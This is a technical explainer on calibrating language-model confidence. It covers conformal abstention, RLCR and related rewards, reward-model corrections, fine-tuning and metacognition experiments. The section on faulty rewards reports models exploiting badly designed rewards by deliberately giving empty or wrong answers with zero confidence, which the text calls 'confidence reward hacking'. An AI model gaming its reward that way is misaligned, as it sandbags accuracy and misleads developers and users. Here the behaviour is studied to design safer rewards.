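The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new question could equally well have been any of the $n+1$ questions. Suppose we knew the marks for all of them and chose the lowest threshold that let through wrong answers to at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the questions. The new answer would then be one of those errors with probability at most $\alpha$. We don't know its mark, so the rule adds 1 to the error count as if the new answer were wrong, which can only make the threshold stricter.

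The confidence scores don't have to be calibrated, since the rule uses only their order. But the guarantee limits errors as a share of all questions, including those the model declines. If the model answers 20 percent of questions and gets 5 percent of all questions wrong, a quarter of its answers are wrong. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) makes this criticism of earlier work and instead aims to guarantee accuracy among the answers given, because users can see whether the model has answered. Like the bound for the threshold rule, the guarantee is only an average over subjects.

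The model meets the guarantee by declining some questions, and how many it must decline depends on how well its confidence scores separate correct answers from wrong ones. In the simulation by Yona and colleagues, whose 5 percent target is also a share of all questions, a conformal threshold would discard about half of the correct answers. Strict limits also require many calibration questions. With fewer than 999, no threshold can satisfy the formula for $\alpha = 0.001$, so the model must decline everything.

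### When the questions change

A threshold chosen using trivia questions comes with no guarantee for medical questions. Temperature scaling has the same limitation, because Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out questions and later ones come from the same distribution.

If only the mix of questions changes, a developer can sometimes compensate by giving more weight to calibration questions like the new ones. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) states that this works only if the model is as likely as before to answer a given kind of question correctly, and the calibration set covers every kind that users will ask. For example, a developer can't learn how often a model is right about drug doses by reweighting a calibration set that contains only trivia.

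Some corrections work better than others when the test data differ from the calibration data. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) estimates confidence from agreement between a model's answers, without labelled examples. When the researchers calibrated on some languages and tested on others, the method's calibration error averaged 0.08, compared with 0.14 for raw token probabilities. A variant that relied on token probabilities was well calibrated when the two sets of data were similar, but did worse than the uncorrected probabilities when they contained different kinds of mathematics problem. The formal guarantee did not apply in any of the tests where the data changed.

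A threshold can become invalid even when the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models on four datasets while varying the sampling temperature and the quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer digits to save memory. Either change could alter the scores enough to break the guarantee, and tests that used the same settings for calibration and evaluation substantially overstated reliability. A developer who quantizes a model or changes its temperature therefore needs to set the threshold again.

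## Training with rewards for accurate confidence

A developer can reward a model for accurate confidence during training, rather than correct its confidence afterwards, so that the model learns to detect signs that its answer may be wrong.

### Rewarding correctness and confidence together

Damani and colleagues, in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have a model give an answer and then state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Let $y$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

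$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) uses the standard reward for a correct answer minus the Brier score. At a confidence of 0.9, a correct answer receives a reward of 0.99 and a wrong answer receives −0.81.

Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being correct. Using the earlier formula for the average Brier score, the expected reward is

$$p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

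For any answer, the best confidence is therefore $q=p$, which gives an average reward of $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the answer most likely to be correct still has the highest average reward.

In the earlier example, a model's three possible answers have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of being correct. If the model states its confidence accurately, their average rewards are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Damani and colleagues don't penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, so at the optimum it always gives the first answer and states 60 percent confidence. It is wrong 40 percent of the time, just as it would be at the optimum of ordinary reinforcement learning, but its stated confidence is now accurate. RLCR therefore restores confidence calibration but not generative calibration, because the model still never gives its less likely answers.

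RLCR also doesn't teach a model to decline. If "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer, it earns at most 0, and any attempt with a chance of being right can earn more on average. The developer or user has to set a confidence threshold afterwards and withhold answers that fall below it.

The incentive to improve accuracy is weaker on hard questions. Raising $p$ from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. Under the standard reward, either change adds 0.1.

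### Rewards that favour wrong answers

The correctness term is essential. With the squared penalty alone, a model that tries to answer correctly and states its confidence honestly earns $-p(1-p)$ on average, which is never above zero. It can avoid the penalty entirely by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence.

A logarithmic score can fail even with a correctness reward. It adds $\ln q$ to the reward for a correct answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. This score is also proper, so the best confidence is still $q=p$, but the expected reward becomes

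$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

At $p=0.2$, the expected reward for an honest attempt is about −0.30, whereas an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, earns 0. An honest attempt has a positive expected reward only if $p$ is above about 0.65. The table shows the expected reward for an honest attempt under each design.

| Chance of being correct | Squared penalty alone | Correctness plus logarithmic score | Correctness minus squared penalty |
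|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | −0.16 | −0.30 | 0.04 |
| 50 percent | −0.25 | −0.19 | 0.25 |
| 80 percent | −0.16 | 0.30 | 0.64 |

Damani and colleagues tried both faulty designs. They further trained a model that had already learned to answer questions, using the squared penalty alone. It began to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, so its accuracy and calibration error both fell to zero. They prevented this by applying the penalty only to the part of the text where the model assesses its answer and states its confidence. Accuracy then stayed at 62.0 percent, with a calibration error of 0.08.

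One test of the logarithmic score used an artificial task in which the model sees up to five random draws from a set of five options and predicts the next one. It may also answer −1, which is never correct. Training with the logarithmic score led the model to answer −1 with zero confidence almost every time. With RLCR, the model predicted 34.4 percent of the draws correctly, with a calibration error of 0.02. On real reading questions, training with the logarithmic score didn't cause this failure, but accuracy was 59.5 percent, compared with 62.1 percent for RLCR.

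Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, work out which rewards are safe. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a correct answer with confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. Accurate confidence and the most likely answer are both optimal if

$$\frac{f'(c)}{1-c} = -\frac{g'(c)}{c} \ge 0$$

at every confidence, and a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one as confidence approaches zero. The second condition exposes both faulty designs. At zero confidence, the squared penalty alone gives −1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The logarithmic score gives minus infinity for a correct answer. In RLCR, both rewards are 0. Doubling RLCR's squared penalty would break the condition, because a correct answer with zero confidence would then earn −1.

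A reward that fails this test may lead a model to answer only some questions wrongly. Tan and colleagues found that models can do this deliberately on practical datasets, and they call this confidence reward hacking. Reasonable overall accuracy therefore doesn't show that a reward is safe.

### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but two thirds of the questions lacked one or both of the necessary paragraphs. The researchers then tested the model on HotpotQA questions with both necessary paragraphs, and on six other tests of trivia, mathematics, common sense and science. The table gives the expected calibration error of each model's stated confidence, except in the third row, where a separate classifier supplies the confidence.

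| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other tests | Calibration error on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7 percent | 0.53 | 53.3 percent | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0 percent | 0.37 | 53.9 percent | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward and a separate classifier | 63.0 percent | 0.07 | 53.9 percent | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1 percent | 0.03 | 56.2 percent | 0.21 |

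RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lost about one percentage point of accuracy. Its confidence also became informative, with an AUROC of 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the other tests, compared with 0.50 on both after training with the correctness reward. The base model's poor calibration here is consistent with the good results for base models described earlier, because those came from measuring agreement among sampled answers instead of a stated confidence.

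A calibration error of 0.21 outside the training domain is still large. RLCR also left some contradictions between the model's stated confidences. If only one answer can be right, the confidences a model states for different answers shouldn't add up to more than 1. After RLCR, their total stayed close to 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded 1 on other tests, though by less than after ordinary training.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 15,000 mathematics problems. RLCR and the correctness reward gave almost the same accuracy, 72.7 and 72.9 percent, but RLCR reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. On other subjects, RLCR reduced the calibration error from 0.49 to 0.25, and its accuracy was 50.9 percent, compared with 52.5 percent for the correctness reward. The separate classifier matched RLCR's calibration on mathematics and was better at separating correct answers from incorrect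 ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. But it requires a second large model, and its calibration error on other subjects was 0.33, compared with RLCR's 0.25.

One variant was first trained on 500 examples of how to discuss the uncertainty in a solution. It had the lowest calibration error, at 0.08 on mathematics and 0.18 elsewhere, but its accuracy outside mathematics fell to 43.8 percent. The model often found the right answer but then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. A one-line warning in the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8 percent, so most of the loss came from a formatting habit learned in training on mathematics.

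RLCR models write an analysis of what might be wrong before they state their confidence. Removing this analysis at test time raised the calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.03 to 0.09 and shortened the average response from 249 to 113 tokens. Asking the model trained for correctness to write the same kind of analysis lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward rather than the analysis.

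How much RLCR helps depends on the starting model. With OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, the calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.09, compared with 0.38 under the correctness reward. With Qwen3-8B it was still 0.23, compared with 0.36. In both cases accuracy was within one percentage point of ordinary training.

### Keeping accuracy on harder problems

RLCR's loss of accuracy may not stay small on harder problems. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with several methods and found that RLCR improved calibration but was noticeably less accurate than training for correctness alone. The paper attributes this to a conflict between the two goals during training. In an overconfident model, the changes that make correct answers more probable also tend to raise confidence, while better calibration requires lowering it.

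This conflict is compatible with the proof that RLCR rewards the most likely answer, because the proof describes the optimum and the conflict arises while training approaches it. The paper's calculation of the conflict treats the accuracy that confidence should match as fixed. In practice, each gain in accuracy narrows the gap between an overconfident model's confidence and its accuracy, so the conflict may be weaker than calculated.

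The proposed remedy, decoupled calibration policy optimisation (DCPO), applies the reward for correctness only to the reasoning and the answer, and the reward for calibration only to the tokens that state the confidence. Across five mathematics tests, DCPO matched the accuracy of correctness-only training and outperformed RLCR by 4.3 percent. It reduced the calibration error from 0.435 in the starting model to 0.128.

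DCPO also uses a steadier target for confidence than the correctness of a single answer, which would jump between 0 and 1 on a question that the model gets right 60 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning of this kind already samples a group of answers to each question, and the share that are correct varies much less. For that question, the share among 16 answers has a standard deviation of about 0.12, compared with 0.49 for a single answer. DCPO combines this share with the result for the individual answer, because different answers to the same question can deserve different confidence.

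Measuring the share of correct answers requires a reference answer to each question. The share of answers that agree can be measured without one, but using it as the target can reward confidence in wrong answers. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) shows this with Qwen3-4B, trained on competition problems with agreement in the current group of answers as the confidence target. On some problems, the model's answers increasingly converged on a wrong one. As agreement rose towards 100 percent, so did the confidence that training rewarded. The paper's method avoids this by caching its confidence targets instead of recomputing them from each new group.

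*RL-ARC* (2026) keeps RLCR's reward but trains on the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning as well as in its final answer. Its stated aim is to improve calibration without a substantial loss of accuracy, a more modest goal than removing the trade-off.

### Rewards averaged over thresholds

Kalai and colleagues' open rubrics, which deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer at a stated threshold $t$, also lead to this reward. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first used this scoring directly as a training reward in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. For each mathematics problem, they drew a threshold uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and put it in the prompt.

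The training didn't work, as the model declined to answer about equally often whatever threshold the prompt stated. It declined too often at a threshold of 0, where wrong answers lose no points, and was still overconfident at a threshold of 1. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the noise in this form of training. The size of the penalties may also have contributed, since a wrong answer loses 99 points at a threshold of 0.99, and the average penalty over all thresholds is infinite.

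They then had the model state a confidence $q$ instead of showing it a threshold. For any threshold $t$, the answer counts if $q$ is at least $t$, and otherwise the model counts as having declined. They also rescaled the points so that a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and declining $2t-1$. This keeps the threshold for answering at $t$ but prevents very large penalties. Doubling each score in the earlier scheme that gives $t$ points for declining, then subtracting 1, produces these scores. Applying the same change to that scheme's average over all thresholds gives $y-(q-y)^2$, which is exactly the RLCR reward. Training a model to report accurate confidence is therefore the same task as training it to decline at every possible threshold, as long as all thresholds are weighted equally.

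The thresholds needn't matter equally. A developer of medical software might care mostly about high thresholds and give them more weight. Tan and colleagues prove that every safe reward is a weighted average of Kalai and colleagues' scores over thresholds, apart from constants added to the rewards for correct and wrong answers. By choosing the weights, they make some rewards that penalise overconfidence more than equal underconfidence, and others that do the opposite. In experiments, models trained with these rewards tended to err in the direction that was penalised less, which could be useful when a model can't learn to be perfectly calibrated.

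Wu and colleagues' own alternative puts more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1. It leads to a logarithmic reward that doesn't have the fault described above, because it cuts confidence off at a small minimum $\epsilon$ and shifts the score so that a correct answer at that minimum earns 0. Apart from a constant factor, an honest attempt then earns

$$p\ln\frac{p}{\epsilon} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\epsilon}$$

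which is never negative and rises with $p$ once $p$ is above $\epsilon$. So a logarithmic score can be safe if its lowest values are chosen carefully.

### A small model compared with frontier models

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. They also tried estimating confidence without any extra text. PPO, their main reinforcement learning algorithm, trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward. If the reward is correctness, the critic's prediction at the end of an answer estimates the chance that the answer is right.

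The accuracies in the table are for models that answer every problem. The frontier models were leading models of 2025, and the researchers simply asked them to state their confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Smoothed calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, before training | 29.1 percent | 0.632 | 0.715 |
| Trained for correctness | 36.1 percent | 0.560 | 0.786 |
| Trained with the averaged reward | 39.5 percent | 0.177 | 0.902 |
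| Trained for correctness, with the critic's confidence | 38.7 percent | 0.061 | 0.881 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4 percent | 0.431 | 0.699 |
| o4-mini | 52.7 percent | 0.164 | 0.738 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0 percent | 0.160 | 0.706 |

The averaged reward greatly improved calibration and discrimination without reducing accuracy. The small model separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than every frontier model in the comparison did. GPT-5 and o4-mini were slightly better calibrated than the model trained to state its confidence, but not better calibrated than the version that used the critic.

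Wu and colleagues' main result compares a model's ratio of correct to wrong answers when it answers everything with its ratio when it declines according to its confidence, averaged over all thresholds. Declining raised the ratio from about 0.65 to 1.5, a factor of about 2.2, for the small model trained with the averaged reward, and from 2.1 to 2.6, a factor of 1.2, for GPT-5. GPT-5 improved less but started much higher, so someone who wanted few errors and many answers would still have chosen it.

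The comparison also favours the small model because its training used the same kind of problem as the test. Wu and colleagues therefore tested the model, which had trained only on mathematics, on SimpleQA. It answered 5.8 percent of the factual questions correctly. Training raised its AUROC from 0.561 to 0.704 and lowered its calibration error from 0.821 to 0.459. They describe this as comparable to frontier models and conclude that calibration is a skill that carries over between subjects.

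Discrimination seems to carry over, but calibration remains poor. With an accuracy of 5.8 percent, a calibration error of 0.459 means the small model's average confidence is roughly 50 percent. A constant confidence of 6 percent would give an error close to zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as badly as the small model, at 0.451, but Grok 4 had an error of 0.307 and GPT-5 only 0.098. The critic's confidence transferred worse, with an error of 0.665.

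Long answers may need a separate confidence for each step, but marking every step takes a lot of work. Wu and colleagues trained on the final result alone by combining the confidences of all the steps into one. Multiplying ten confidences of 80 percent gives the whole solution about 11 percent, which may be accurate even though every step looks fairly safe. If the lowest confidence is used instead, the model has to give its weakest step about 11 percent to express the same confidence in the solution. Taking the lowest identified wrong steps better, with an AUROC of 0.788, compared with 0.741 for multiplication and 0.617 before training.

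### Correcting the reward model

RLCR and the averaged reward need questions whose answers a program can mark, or that at least have a reference answer. For open-ended requests, developers rely on a reward model, and many reward models give higher scores to confident responses. Leng and colleagues propose two corrections that don't require reference answers.

The first method, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. It starts with pairs of responses, one of which people preferred, and makes two copies of each response, one with a high confidence score and one with a low score. The reward model then learns to give the better response a higher reward when its confidence score is high, and the worse response a higher reward when its confidence score is low.

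In the second, PPO-C, they leave the reward model alone and adjust its scores. They remove the stated confidence from the response, obtain its score $\hat r$, and compare this with a running average $\Delta$ of recent scores. With the confidence $s$ on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward is

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \Delta)(s - 0.5)$$

If the running average is 1, a response that scores 2 receives a reward of 2.8 with confidence 0.9 and 1.2 with confidence 0.1. A response that scores 0 receives −0.8 with confidence 0.9 and 0.8 with confidence 0.1.

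This adjustment discourages confidence in poor answers, but it isn't a proper scoring rule. It is linear in $s$, so the best confidence is always at one end of the scale. If an answer has a 60 percent chance of scoring one point above the average and a 40 percent chance of scoring one point below, the expected adjustment is highest at $s=1$, so training favors reporting full confidence rather than 60 percent. PPO-M likewise trains the reward model only on whether confidence should be high or low.

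The corrections nevertheless reduced overconfidence in most tests. On common-sense questions, PPO-C lowered the calibration error of Llama3-8B from 0.173 to 0.046 compared with ordinary PPO, and accuracy rose slightly, from 76.4 to 77.0 percent. On school mathematics with written reasoning, it lowered the calibration error from 0.257 to 0.155 and raised accuracy from 73.9 to 76.4 percent. But on questions of professional knowledge, accuracy fell from 50.5 to 48.0 percent.

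Stated confidence became only slightly better at separating correct answers from errors. On the mathematics problems, PPO-C's AUROC was 0.56, up from 0.52, so a confidence threshold could not remove many errors without also removing many correct answers. General conversational ability was almost unchanged. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades replies out of 10, Llama3-8B scored 8.00 with ordinary PPO, 8.05 with PPO-M and 7.87 with PPO-C.

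### Calibration-aware fine-tuning

Another approach is to finish post-training with a short return to cross-entropy loss. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) took four models that had learned from human preferences and fine-tuned each on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, minimising the negative log probability of the correct letter. Cross-entropy is a proper loss, so this training favours calibrated probabilities for the same reason that pretraining does. Adding a penalty for calibration error made little difference at this stage.

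The table compares the result with temperature scaling, which can't change accuracy.

| Model | Calibration error before | With temperature scaling | After fine-tuning | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 62.3 → 64.1 percent |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 43.4 → 44.8 percent |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 62.1 → 66.1 percent |
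| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 63.3 → 65.1 percent |

No model lost accuracy. On science questions from a test not used in training, accuracy also rose for all four models, but fine-tuning calibrated only OLMo and Mistral clearly better than temperature scaling did. In direct comparisons of chat responses, GPT-4 rated the fine-tuned model better than the original version 62 percent of the time for OLMo, but 46 percent of the time for Vicuna.

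Xiao and colleagues then trained the models to predict the text of the questions as well as the answers, with an explicit penalty for calibration error. This raised the Llama model's accuracy on the training subjects to 83.4 percent, but it also raised calibration error from 0.024 to 0.090. On the separate science test, accuracy was 79.9 percent, compared with 80.0 percent after the simpler fine-tuning. Without the penalty, accuracy on the training subjects reached about 90 percent, but calibration was poor. With the penalty alone, the model guessed at random among the four letters, so it was right 25 percent of the time and almost perfectly calibrated. RLCR fails in a similar way without a correctness term.

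To explain the trade-off, Xiao and colleagues define a critical accuracy, which is the highest that a perfectly calibrated model of a given type can reach. A model below it can become calibrated without losing accuracy, while a model above it cannot, by definition, be perfectly calibrated. Nobody knows the critical accuracy of a real network. The limit applies to models whose letter probabilities serve as both the answer and the confidence. A developer can avoid it by keeping the model's top answer and reporting a separately corrected confidence.

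### What models learn when they predict their own accuracy

When any of these methods makes a model's confidence more accurate, the model might have learned to recognise its errors, or only to notice when it is undecided. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) describes an experiment designed to distinguish these two possibilities.

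They used ten open-weight models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. For each question, they recorded two numbers from the probabilities that a model gave to the options. Accuracy was the probability of the correct option. Consistency measured how strongly the model favoured any one option, whether right or wrong:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{\text{entropy of the option probabilities}}{\ln(\text{number of options})}$$

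If a model gives 97 percent to one wrong option out of four and 1 percent to each of the others, its accuracy is 0.01 but its consistency is about 0.88. A copy of each model was then trained to predict its accuracy before answering, with squared error as the loss. The training and test questions covered different topics.

The correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy on the test questions rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after. Part of this improvement may come from the trained models giving their confidence through a small added output instead of in words.

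On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's predicted accuracy had a correlation of 0.81 with its actual accuracy and 0.94 with its consistency. It predicted high accuracy for many questions on which it reliably chose the same wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25 percent, the rate for random guessing, although its actual accuracy was often lower. On arithmetic, the correlation was instead higher with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

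This is probably because the arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, whereas the medical test covered new topics such as ophthalmology. When Yax and colleagues tested arithmetic-trained models on the science and medical questions, the models' predictions followed consistency instead of accuracy. Across 38,581 test questions, the less a question resembled the training data, the more closely predictions followed consistency. The models also learned to use consistency early in training, but took longer to learn to predict accuracy on familiar questions.

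Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can detect how uncertain it is about any question but has no general way to check whether its beliefs are true. It may be unable to distinguish a firmly held false belief from a true one. On familiar topics, the model can judge its accuracy better by learning where it tends to fail, as an outside observer could.

The evidence is limited to small models that chose from listed options without writing out their reasoning. The training also left the copies unable to answer questions, whereas RLCR trains a single model both to answer and to assess its answer. Models that reason about their uncertainty might find errors that these models missed.

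If the result holds more widely, then on unfamiliar subjects confidence training, like semantic entropy, will often miss a wrong answer that the model always gives. A developer who wants to catch repeated errors about drug doses probably needs to include marked questions about drug doses in the training, because good results on trivia or mathematics don't show that the model can recognise errors about doses.
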